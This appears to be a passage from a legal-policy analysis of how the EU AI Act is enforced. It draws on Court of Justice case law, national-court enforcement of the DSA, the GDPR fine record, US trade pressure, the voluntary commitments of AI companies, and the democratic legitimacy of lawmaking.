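In two years the Sofia court has not obtained a ruling on the Act. Both disputes rested on Article 86 before it applied, and in both it was doubtful whether the system was on the high-risk list. Smith likewise found that the problems went beyond timing. A person who wants an early ruling would do better to rely on a prohibition in Article 5 or on the transparency duties, which already apply. Neither would require a judge to classify the system as high-risk.

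The Court is also dealing with AI under laws older than the AI Act. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion in its first case on generative AI, which concerns copyright. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that Szpunar concluded chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they use online articles to answer users in real time. The opinion does not bind the judges.

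### Who can annul what

A judge in Munich who finds an article of the AI Act unclear may interpret it without asking the Court of Justice, unless the judge's decision cannot be appealed. A judge who thinks the article is *invalid* must always refer the question to that court. This rule comes from *Foto-Frost* (1987). Customs had let a German company import binoculars made in East Germany duty-free but later demanded the duty, and the Commission refused to let Germany waive the debt. The finance court in Hamburg thought the refusal was unlawful and asked the Court of Justice whether a national court could declare it invalid.

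The Court of Justice ruled that national courts may examine the validity of an EU act and reject the arguments against it, but only the Court may declare it invalid. If each national court could do so, an EU rule might bind companies in Germany and not in France. The judges added that the EU institution that adopted the act has a right to take part in the proceedings in Luxembourg and can defend the act there. They then declared the Commission's decision invalid, so the importer won.

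A national court can temporarily protect a company while the Court of Justice decides whether an EU law is valid. Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur orders the Munich company to withdraw its recruitment tool, and the administrative court in Cologne seriously doubts that the EU article behind the order is valid. Under the *Zuckerfabrik* judgment of 1991, the Cologne court may suspend the order if it refers the question of validity to the Court of Justice, the company would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the court takes into account the EU's interest in applying the law.

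Companies also cannot use the reference to contest an AI Office decision that they failed to challenge in time. In *TWD* (1994), the Court held that a company that clearly could have challenged an EU decision before the EU courts, but missed the deadline, cannot challenge it later in a national court. A developer that lets the two months pass after a fine therefore can no longer contest it in either the EU courts or a national court.

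| Act | Who can set it aside | What a national court can do |
|---|---|---|
| An article of the AI Act | Court of Justice; the General Court in a direct action by a company | Uphold it, or refer the question of its validity |
| AI Office decision, such as a fine | General Court, with an appeal to the Court of Justice | Follow it, or refer the question of its validity if the company did not miss its chance to sue |
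| Commission decision on whether a national ban is justified | General Court, with an appeal to the Court of Justice | The same |
| National authority's order or fine | National courts | Annul or change it |
| National law that conflicts with the AI Act | National legislators, or a constitutional court where national law allows it | Refuse to apply it |

The third row of the table could complicate cross-border cases. If Poland objected to the German ban and the Commission decided that the ban was justified, the company could still ask the Cologne court to annul the Bundesnetzagentur's order, but the judges there could not contradict the Commission's decision. The company would probably have to challenge that decision before the General Court as well.

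### When a national judge authorises an inspection

In some member states, officials need a judge's permission to search business premises. Article 75a(4) requires the AI Office to seek that permission for inspections there, and lets it apply elsewhere as a precaution, for example if it expects the company to refuse entry.

The national judge must promptly check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the AI Office to explain why it suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company was involved. But under the text from the Council of the European Union, the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's file. Only the EU courts can review the legality of the inspection decision.

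This division comes from *Roquette Frères* (2002). The Commission suspected the company, a French starch producer, of taking part in a price-fixing cartel, and a judge in Lille authorised the search. Roquette let the officials in but appealed. It argued that French law required the judge to verify that there were grounds for suspicion, and that he had seen no evidence of any. France's highest civil and criminal court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

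The Court of Justice held that the French judge could not substitute their own view for the Commission's on whether the inspection was needed, or insist on seeing its evidence. But the Commission had to describe the suspected infringement and the company's role in it, say what it was looking for, and indicate that it held solid information to support its suspicion. A judge who found the explanation insufficient had to ask for more information before refusing. The EU wrote these limits into its competition law in 2003, and Article 75a(4) closely follows that text.

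Article 75a(4) is slightly weaker than *Roquette Frères* on one point, because it provides that the judge "may ask" for the explanations, whereas the judgment required the Commission to give them. A careful judge would ask every time, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects premises against arbitrary searches and only the judge can prevent an excessive search beforehand.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a company in Dublin has failed to label its chatbot, and wants to copy the company's records and seize the private phones of 40 employees. The Irish judge could not refuse on the ground that a written request would have been enough, since that is a question of necessity, which the judge cannot review. But the judge could well find that seizing the phones is excessive for a labelling breach.

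The company can challenge the inspection decision before the General Court, usually after the officials have left. If the company wins, the AI Office cannot use what the officials found. This protects a company facing a fine more than one that mainly wanted to keep its documents private.

### Whether civil courts can apply duties that the Commission enforces

Article 75a(4) precisely defines the national judge's role in an inspection, but the AI Act has no such provision for a judge who hears a lawsuit against a company that the AI Office supervises. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers, and Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for certain AI systems. This wording clearly excludes a national regulator such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, but it is unsettled whether it also excludes a civil court, for example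 in Hamburg.

#### The model from competition law

In competition law, the Commission and national courts apply the same treaty rules side by side, and the Court of Justice explained in *Masterfoods* (2000) how to avoid contradictory rulings. HB, an ice cream maker in Ireland, lent freezers to shops on condition that they stored only HB products in them. Masterfoods, which sold Mars ice cream, wanted shops to use those freezers for its products too. The Irish High Court found HB's condition lawful, but in 1998 the Commission found that it broke EU competition law, and HB asked the EU courts to annul that decision. The Irish Supreme Court, which was hearing Masterfoods' appeal, then asked the Court of Justice what it should do.

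The Court of Justice held that a national court cannot issue a judgment that contradicts a Commission decision on the same conduct, even if a lower court has already reached the opposite result. If the company has challenged the decision, the national court should normally wait for the final judgment or refer a question on the decision's validity. It should also avoid contradicting a decision that the Commission is still preparing.

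Decisions that make a company's commitments binding work differently, and the AI Office may well close its first cases this way. In *Gasorba* (2017), the Commission had accepted commitments from the Spanish oil company Repsol about its contracts with petrol stations, and a station operator then asked a court to declare its own contract void. The Court of Justice allowed the claim to go ahead because a decision that accepts commitments does not find that the conduct was lawful. The national judge had to treat the Commission's preliminary view as an indication that the contract restricted competition.

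#### The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

These rulings assume that the national court has the power to decide. Two newer laws extend the approach to fields in which the Commission is the main or only public enforcer. The Commission is the only public enforcer of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) against the largest platforms, but Article 39 lets national courts ask it for information or an opinion, lets it submit comments to them, and forbids them to contradict its decisions. These rules imply that national courts can apply the DMA. In the Cologne case about Meta's AI training, the judges considered the consumer centre's DMA claim and rejected it on the merits.

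The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closer comparison because its wording is similar to the AI Act's. The DSA gives the Commission exclusive powers over the special duties of very large platforms. Its Article 82 contains a rule like the one in *Masterfoods*, and its Article 54 allows people to claim compensation.

#### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom tested this in Amsterdam. It objected that Facebook and Instagram users could hardly find the option of a feed not based on profiling, and that the apps did not keep their choice. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer this option, and it is one of the duties for which the Commission has exclusive powers.

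In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom started summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for provisional orders. On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to change the apps within two weeks.

Meta asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026 (Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025)). The appeal judges granted a limited postponement, according to Bits of Freedom (2025). Most Dutch users have had the choice since the beginning of 2026, Bits of Freedom (2026) reported in February. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the appeal itself and again ruled for Bits of Freedom (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026)). The organisation announced that users' freedom of choice would remain intact (Bits of Freedom (2026)).

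The apps changed about nine months after the complaint and about three months after the first order. The Commission's first fine under the DSA took almost two years. The Dutch judges were fast partly because they interpreted the DSA themselves. A reference to the Court of Justice would probably have taken longer than the whole case. But the order covers only Dutch users, and a court in another country could interpret the same duty differently.

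DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) treats the case as a model of private enforcement of the DSA. The case is useful evidence for the AI Act but weak authority, because the orders were provisional and came from the courts of one country. The dispute also involved the DSA's general rules on manipulative design, over which the Commission's powers are not exclusive. Most importantly, the DSA, unlike the AI Act, was written with private lawsuits in mind and has rules for coordinating them.

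#### The arguments for general-purpose models

If the novelist whose opt-out a developer ignored sued under Article 53, she would immediately face the question of whether only the Commission may enforce it. She would also have to show that the article protects individuals. A court could accept that it does and still hold that she cannot enforce it herself.

The developer would first argue that Article 88 gives the Commission the power to "enforce" the duties, and that a court enforces a duty, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it orders a company to comply. It would add that the legislators knew how to provide for lawsuits, having done so in the DMA and the DSA two years earlier. It could also argue that a model is usually the same product in all 27 countries, so an injunction in Hamburg could force a change everywhere. If a court in Milan then ordered a different change, the developer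 might be unable to obey both courts.

The Commission's expertise is another reason to leave these questions to it, especially those about the duties in Article 55. Judging whether a developer has done enough against the risk of cyberattacks requires tests that need access to the model. The AI Office can demand that access and appoint specialists, but a district judge with a general caseload has neither the tools nor the staff to carry out such tests.

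The novelist could reply that a civil court does not supervise anyone, because it decides only what one party owes another and cannot inspect a developer, fine it or order a recall for the public's benefit. On this reading, "exclusive" divides the work between authorities. Recital 31 of the AI Omnibus, in the text from the Council of the European Union, supports this reading. It describes the Commission's competence over models and the AI Office's competence over systems, and lists cases in which responsibility stays with "the relevant national competent authority". The legislators were choosing between the AI Office and national authorities, and the recital does not mention courts.

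She could also rely on Article 110, which lets consumer organisations bring actions over breaches of any part of the Act, with no exception for model providers. But the underlying directive lets member states assign such actions to an administrative authority instead of a court, so this argument is not decisive.

The novelist's best argument comes from the treaties. Under *Muñoz* and Opinion 1/09, national courts must protect the rights that EU regulations give to individuals. If Article 53 gives her a right, a ban on lawsuits would leave her no way to enforce it, because she cannot file a formal complaint with the AI Office and almost certainly could not challenge its inaction before the General Court. The Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. A judge would need clearer wording than "exclusive powers" to conclude that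 the legislators meant to remove that remedy. The argument is much weaker for Article 55, which protects the public from large-scale risks and probably gives no individual a right.

Most likely, civil courts will be able to apply the precise duties, such as respecting opt-outs, and will leave the assessment of systemic risks to the AI Office. They would then follow *Masterfoods* even without a coordination rule in the Act, because the Court based that judgment partly on member states' general duty to cooperate loyally with the EU.

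That rule would not prevent every conflict, because it protects Commission decisions about particular conduct, and the Commission's finding that the Code of Practice is adequate is a general assessment. If the developer in the novelist's case had followed the Code's copyright measures and satisfied the AI Office, the Hamburg court could still find that Article 53 required more and rule against the developer.

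Any national court could get the question of exclusivity settled by asking the Court of Justice to interpret Article 88, but none appears to have done so. If a court did so in January 2027 and the Court of Justice took its average time, the answer would come around June 2028.

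## Practical arguments and the record of earlier EU laws

Supporters of national enforcement point out that people can complain to an office in their own country and language. Supporters of central enforcement expect the Commission to hire better specialists and apply one interpretation across the EU. Civil courts have the advantage that no government can tell them to drop a case. Companies often prefer codes and pledges because they can agree on them in months. The AI Act is too new to test these claims, but the EU has used the same enforcement methods in other fields for years. Researchers have also scored AI companies on promises they made in 2023.

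### National authorities and the GDPR

National authorities have enforced the GDPR since May 2018. Under the law's "one-stop-shop", a company that processes data in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest cases, including those about Meta, Google and OpenAI.

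A user in Vienna who complains about Meta can write to the Austrian authority, which passes the case to Dublin. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. This process led to the largest GDPR fine. The Irish authority had proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, without a fine. Other authorities objected, the Board sided with them, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

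#### Fines

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts total GDPR fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of that, or 57 per cent, including eight of the ten largest fines. The law firm counted only fines that were public in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and it warns that successful appeals may have reduced the total. The figures are for fines imposed, which can be much more than authorities have collected while companies contest the fines in court.

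The two most active authorities work very differently. In 2025 Ireland issued four fines totalling nearly €531 million and France issued 84 totalling €486 million, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. Together they accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the value of all fines that year. Almost all of the Irish sum came from one €530 million fine against TikTok for transferring data to China, so a single decision can change the annual figures substantially.

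These sums are weak evidence of deterrence. The €1.2 billion fine was about 1 per cent of Meta's turnover that year, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent, and Ireland has fined the group several times since 2021. A critic could conclude that Meta treats the fines as a cost of doing business. But the cases concerned different products and often conduct from years earlier, and nobody knows how many breaches the fear of a fine prevented at companies that were never fined.

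#### Complaints and delays

Most complaints do not lead to a fine. In 2025 the Irish authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 163 of them ended in an amicable settlement and only six in a decision. A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, such as a copy of their data, at no cost. But it does little for other users, because the authority does not decide whether the company broke the law.

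The published figures measure delay only indirectly. Of the 2,569 formal complaints that Ireland concluded in 2025, 1,691, or about two-thirds, had arrived before that year, though some of them may have been only weeks old when 2025 began. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 per cent more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734, so its backlog grew by more than 4,000.

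Large investigations take much longer than ordinary complaints. The Irish authority opened its inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025.

The record is better on uniformity. The authorities started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025, up from 982 in 2024, and 572 led to final decisions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. For the second year running, the Board did not have to settle any dispute with a binding decision. The Board interprets this as growing consensus, but it could also mean that authorities have become less willing to spend months arguing with the Irish authority. The lack of binding decisions is consistent with either explanation.

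#### The new procedural rules

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border cases. It applies from 2 April 2027. Authorities in every member state will have to accept complaints on the basis of the same information, and the lead authority will have to share a summary of the key issues with the others early, before it has settled on an outcome. Complainants and companies will have the right to comment during the case. Investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, or 12 months for simple cases, with an extension of up to 12 months for the most complex ones.

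If these time limits had applied to the TikTok inquiry, the Irish authority would have had to finish by about the end of 2023, some 16 months before it did. But authorities face no fine for missing a deadline, and the regulation gives the Irish authority no extra staff. Complainants will probably benefit most from a missed deadline by using it as evidence when they sue an authority for failing to act.

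#### How far the GDPR is a guide to the AI Act

The AI Act avoids the worst weakness of the one-stop-shop. It has no lead authority, so a slow regulator in one country cannot stop another from investigating a recruitment tool on its own market. This duplicates work and may produce conflicting results. For chatbots and other systems under the AI Office, the Act has moved the bottleneck from Dublin to Brussels, where one office again handles the largest companies and has only a small staff of technical evaluators.

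The GDPR may be too optimistic a model for smaller companies. When it took effect, nearly every member state had a data protection authority with years of experience, because a 1995 EU directive had required one. Many states missed the deadline for naming AI authorities by more than ten months, and the offices they choose will often be new to the subject.

### The Commission and the Digital Services Act

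Legislators knew about the complaints over Ireland when they wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA), and they gave the Commission the main role in supervising very large platforms and search engines. The DSA and the Digital Markets Act are the closest precedents for the AI Office, which follows similar procedures.

#### From opening a case to a fine

The first DSA fine was against X, Elon Musk's social network. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. The paid blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, the archive of advertisements was unreliable, and X obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the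 checkmark and 90 to remedy the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

Larger fines followed in 2026. The Commission fined the Chinese-owned marketplace Temu €200 million in the first half of the year. In July it fined Alibaba's AliExpress €550 million, a record under the DSA, for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

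| Company and subject | Case opened | Latest result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | Fine of €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu: assessment of the risk of illegal products | October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, first half of 2026 | At most 20 months |
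| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months, without a decision |

The three completed cases took from about eighteen months to a little over two years, less time than the TikTok inquiry under the GDPR. But there are only three, and they were probably the easier ones. Anyone with an account could see the blue checkmark, and officials could find illegal products by searching the shops. When the Commission fined X, it left open the parts of the case about illegal content and manipulation.

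The Meta case shows how slow enforcement can be on a harder subject. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides.

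The Commission can also end a case by agreement, as it did with Meta over the tools for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*). A fine may also lead to further negotiation. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan of five measures, including testing whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. A consumer who bought an unsafe toy from Temu in 2024 will therefore have waited more than two years to learn whether the marketplace has changed.

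#### Whether the Commission has the expertise

Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, argues that the Commission has begun to examine the content of platforms' risk assessments, not just whether they exist. Temu's assessment used general information about online shopping, but the Commission wanted to know what Temu's own recommendation system did. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its platforms incomplete and arbitrary because Meta had neglected outside evidence. Her organisation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, campaigns for strict enforcement and has an interest in presenting these cases as a success, but the Commission's published findings support her account.

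This work resembles what the AI Office will have to do with developers' risk assessments under Article 55 of the AI Act, and skill in reading assessments critically can transfer. Testing a model takes different skills, since the DSA teams could establish many facts from public pages, while the AI Office may need the model's weights and specialists who know how to use them.

#### Grok

The DSA case most relevant to AI concerns Grok, the chatbot on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, which was still running when Vergnolle wrote in December.

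Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and the chatbot Grok and concluded that X should have covered Grok in its risk reports. None of X's three annual reports did, and one classified the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Her conclusion is one scholar's reading of the law, which the Commission has not yet endorsed, but the omission is easy to check in the reports.

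She also asks whether the EU needed a new ban on nudifier tools or more vigorous use of its existing laws. The ban makes the AI Office's work simpler, because the Office no longer has to argue about how well a platform assessed a risk. But the problem with the reports will return under the AI Act. For AI in very large platforms, the AI Office starts from the platform's DSA risk assessment and audit, and if the company has left its chatbot out of them, the Office has nothing to start from.

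### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies the Commission supervises under these laws are American. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a government that dislikes a fine can threaten the same institution with tariffs.

In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had postponed a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. That December, soon after the decision against X, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, threatened to retaliate against European service companies (Fortune (2025)). The possible targets included Mistral AI. The US government also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the country.

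In April 2026 Greer said that his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to prepare trade sanctions in case the talks fail, quotes him in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). On 23 July the Commission nevertheless fined Google €890 million under the Act. Greer's office said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal between the EU and the United States. A day later President Trump announced a trade investigation, predicted a substantial tariff and said the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

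The US government has also turned to the EU's own courts. On 24 September 2026 it applied to support X and Musk in their case before the General Court, where they are seeking to annul the €120 million fine. Theirs is the first challenge to a DSA fine to reach that court. The US Department of Justice gives two main reasons in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). It argues that the Commission stretched its authority to American companies outside the EU's territory, and that it ignored the separation between a company and its shareholders by treating Musk and his other businesses as part of the provider. According to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), the Commission answered that it had a solid case and would defend it in court.

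This lawsuit could directly affect AI fines. The AI Act leaves open whether the maximum fine for a model provider depends on the provider's own turnover or its group's. If the General Court accepts that the Commission may look at everything one owner controls, the Commission would have a strong argument for using group turnover. If the court rejects this, the provider's own turnover would be more likely to count.

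The effect of the pressure is hard to measure. Threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google in its most visible case. Yet two of the three DSA fines were against Chinese-owned marketplaces, while the cases against Meta have so far produced preliminary findings and one settlement. The Commission may be treating American companies carefully, or it may have finished its simpler cases first. Outsiders cannot tell which by counting decisions, because officials do not publish the cases they decided not to open.

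The Commission is probably more exposed to American pressure under the AI Act than under the DSA. The first two companies in line for proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, and only the Commission can act on their models. With other AI systems, Washington would have to put pressure on many authorities at once. Courts and prosecutors are even harder to influence. French prosecutors opened their own investigation of X, and the Amsterdam judges who ordered Meta to change its apps did not have to worry about tariffs. But national governments can still be pressured, and Ireland, which depends heavily on American investment, may be more vulnerable on its own than the Commission.

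### Civil courts and competition law

EU competition law provides the best evidence of how well private lawsuits enforce EU law, because people harmed by a cartel have been able to claim compensation in national courts for decades. For a long time, few did. In a 2004 study for the Commission, the law firm Ashurst found about 60 judgments on such claims in the entire EU, 28 of which awarded damages, and described the field as one of "total underdevelopment".

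In 2014 the EU adopted the Damages Directive to help claimants. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, gives claimants at least five years to sue, and presumes that a cartel caused harm unless the companies prove otherwise. A final decision by a competition authority is binding proof of the breach in the courts of the same country. Decisions by the Commission already had this effect throughout the EU.

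The number of claims then rose steeply. A 2020 Commission report, using a survey of court cases by the economist Jean-François Laborde, put cartel damages cases at about 50 at the beginning of 2014 and 239 in 2019. These numbers cannot be compared directly with Ashurst's, which covered every kind of competition case. The true number of claims was probably higher in both years, because Laborde could include only the cases he found, mostly from published judgments, and his survey leaves out private settlements.

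#### Whether the directive caused the increase

The timing suggests that the directive was only part of the cause. Member states had until December 2016 to put it into national law, and most were late. The Commission said in 2020 that it was too soon to judge the results.

Much of the growth came from lawsuits over a single cartel. In July 2016 the Commission fined several truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices between 1997 and 2011, and hauliers began suing across Europe, above all in Spain. Most of them could not use the directive's new presumption of harm, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in *Volvo and DAF Trucks*, that it does not apply to a cartel that ended before the deadline for putting the directive into national law. But they did have a public decision that proved the breach, invoices that showed what they had paid, and lawyers who could reuse the same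 arguments for thousands of clients.

Truck buyers still waited years for compensation. In 2023 Spain's Supreme Court set a minimum damages estimate of 5 per cent of the purchase price, so a haulier who had paid €100,000 for a truck could expect €5,000 plus interest, at least 12 years after buying it.

#### What is different about AI claims

In competition law, then, public enforcement spared private claimants much of the expense of proving an infringement. The AI Act has no comparable rule. If the Bundesnetzagentur found the recruitment tool biased against women, the engineer could use the finding as evidence, but the Act does not oblige a civil judge to accept it. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have made authorities' decisions binding either.

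Claimants in AI cases also lack invoices to prove their losses. A job applicant whom an AI system ranked too low does not know whether she would otherwise have got the job, and judges award little for distress alone. In a 2025 case about misdirected letters, the Irish Supreme Court called the scope for compensation "very, very modest", according to DLA Piper.

Costs matter more when the sums are small. For the customer who paid about €300 too much interest because of a wrong credit score, a first trial would cost roughly €470 under the German fee scales if both sides had a lawyer, and the loser pays. A complaint to an authority is free. If the judge needed an expert on the scoring software, the customer would usually have to advance the fee, which could easily reach several thousand euros. The engineer would sue in a labour court, where each side pays its own lawyer at first instance, so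 she would not owe the employer's lawyer's fees if she lost but would still have to pay her own if she won.

A civil court rarely has the means to evaluate a frontier model itself, and an outside expert would need the developer's cooperation and weeks of computing time. If the AI Office has already made a finding, a court can build on it, as the courts in the truck cases built on the Commission's decision. For the hardest questions, it therefore makes sense for the AI Office to decide first and for claimants to sue afterwards. This will help claimants only if the Office publishes enough of its reasoning and doesn't close most cases by accepting commitments, which leave open whether there was a breach.

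### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined that September. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws on the same subjects took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most direct test of such promises. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed later, on what they had made public about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored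 zero.

The study relied on what companies had disclosed, so it measures how far the public can check the promises, which may be quite different from how far companies keep them. A company with a score of zero may still protect its weights, since it has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The promises also covered only models more powerful than the best ones of 2023, so a smaller signatory could argue that it had never built one. The study had no comparison group, and companies such as OpenAI might have tested their models just as thoroughly without promising anything.

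The Frontier Safety Commitments from Seoul produced a similar result. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By March 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, had found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. The other eight suffered no penalty for failing to publish one. Counting frameworks is an even cruder method than scoring disclosures, since it does not show whether a company follows its framework when a release date approaches.

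Voluntary rules were much faster to write. Companies and the White House wrote theirs in months, and experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in less than a year, while the AI Act took more than three years. The voluntary rules were faster partly because they left out difficult questions, such as who checks compliance. Negotiation can also be slow when the details matter, as with the late technical standards.

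The findings apply most directly to the Paris Call, which, like the White House commitments, has no supervisor. Its signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, and doing so would make a future study more reliable. Compliance with the Code of Practice is easier to check, because the AI Office can ask signatories for documents that outside researchers never see. It can also ask Meta, which refused to sign, for the same kind of evidence about its models. If the AI Office published comparable results for both groups, researchers could test whether signing a code changes what a company does.

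## Democratic arguments for and against each route

Citizens could object to a voluntary code because nobody they elected decided what it contained, even if it changed companies' behaviour as much as a statute does. Statutes have democratic weaknesses too, because unelected people write much of their detail and few interest groups can afford to follow the drafting. Enforcement is also partly political, since someone has to decide which companies to investigate and what a vague article means.

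### Elected legislators and published votes

Paul Nemitz, then a senior adviser in the Commission's justice department, argued for legislation in a 2018 article on AI and constitutional democracy. He relied on a constitutional principle that parliaments must settle essential matters themselves, especially those that affect fundamental rights. On this view, a company's ethics code should not govern how a machine may assess job applicants, because the people who write it do not answer to voters and nobody can enforce it.

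The Court of Justice defended a similar idea in 1980. The Council had set production quotas for isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch, without waiting for Parliament's opinion. Roquette Frères, the starch producer that later contested a cartel search, sued. The Court annulled the regulation because Parliament's part in lawmaking reflects the principle that the people share in power through a representative assembly. At that time Parliament could only give an opinion on such a law, whereas it could have rejected the AI Act.

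The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The member states' ambassadors had approved the text unanimously a month earlier. About 85 per cent of the members who voted in 2024 backed the Act, but only 65 per cent backed the final AI Omnibus text in June 2026. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that Patriots for Europe, a nationalist group, refused to support the compromise and that French Socialists and liberals largely abstained. Voters who dislike the postponement of the rules for recruitment tools can look up how their members voted and choose someone else in 2029, but they have no such remedy against the people who write technical standards.

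Legislation also binds those who oppose it. Meta could refuse to sign the Code of Practice, but it must still comply with Article 53. A government that loses a vote on a law can challenge it in court, as Germany did after voting against the 1998 tobacco advertising directive.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court made the best-known argument against relying on EU-level majorities in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty. It accepted the treaty but found that the European Parliament does not represent citizens equally. Each German member represents about 870,000 people and each Maltese member fewer than 100,000. The court concluded that national parliaments must keep substantial powers. A critic of the AI Act could add that a government elected in 2027 cannot take its country out of the Act, even if its voters clearly want to leave.

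The Council's voting rule, which takes population into account, partly addresses this objection. The complaint that the Act binds states against their will is also weak, since even France, Germany and Italy, which had opposed binding rules for models, approved the compromise in February 2024. Leaving is difficult, but that is true of any shared law, and a country can press for amendments, as many did in 2025.

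### Lobbying and haste

*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how large technology companies got privileged access to senior policymakers in the last stage of negotiations on the Act. With support from major member states, the companies pressed for weaker rules on foundation models and high-risk systems. Since the final bargaining took place in closed trilogues, most members of Parliament could only accept or reject the result.

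But the companies did not get everything they wanted, since model providers' duties became binding and carry fines. Outsiders can also obtain some of the negotiating papers. In 2018 the General Court annulled Parliament's refusal to give Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, the compromise texts from ongoing trilogues, and Parliament has since had to justify such refusals case by case.

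The preparation of the AI Omnibus is harder to defend. In a January 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl claimed that the wider Digital Omnibus package resulted largely from lobbying by major technology companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* summarises the analysis and carries the companies' responses. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the package's estimates of cost savings as overly simple and one-sided. The Commission had skipped an impact assessment, so legislators had no official analysis to check such estimates against.

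The Commission has prepared other laws in the same way. Parliament elects the European Ombudsman to investigate maladministration in the EU institutions. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared urgent proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had omitted steps such as impact assessments and public consultations (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her findings do not bind the Commission, and these ones did not cover AI. But they undermine the argument that urgency excuses missing evidence, which is also the best excuse for the AI Omnibus.

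ClientEarth, one of the complainants, objects that the Commission increasingly replaces ordinary consultations with "reality checks" that give big lobbies too much weight. The legislators did repair some of the damage to the AI Omnibus, for example by setting fixed start dates and banning nudifier systems.

### Who writes the detail

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars, argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the draft AI Act would happen in standardisation. The Act requires a recruitment tool to be accurate, for example, but an engineer has to know how large an error is acceptable and how to measure it. If a harmonised standard sets that limit and the method, private bodies have made a choice that affects every woman the tool ranks.

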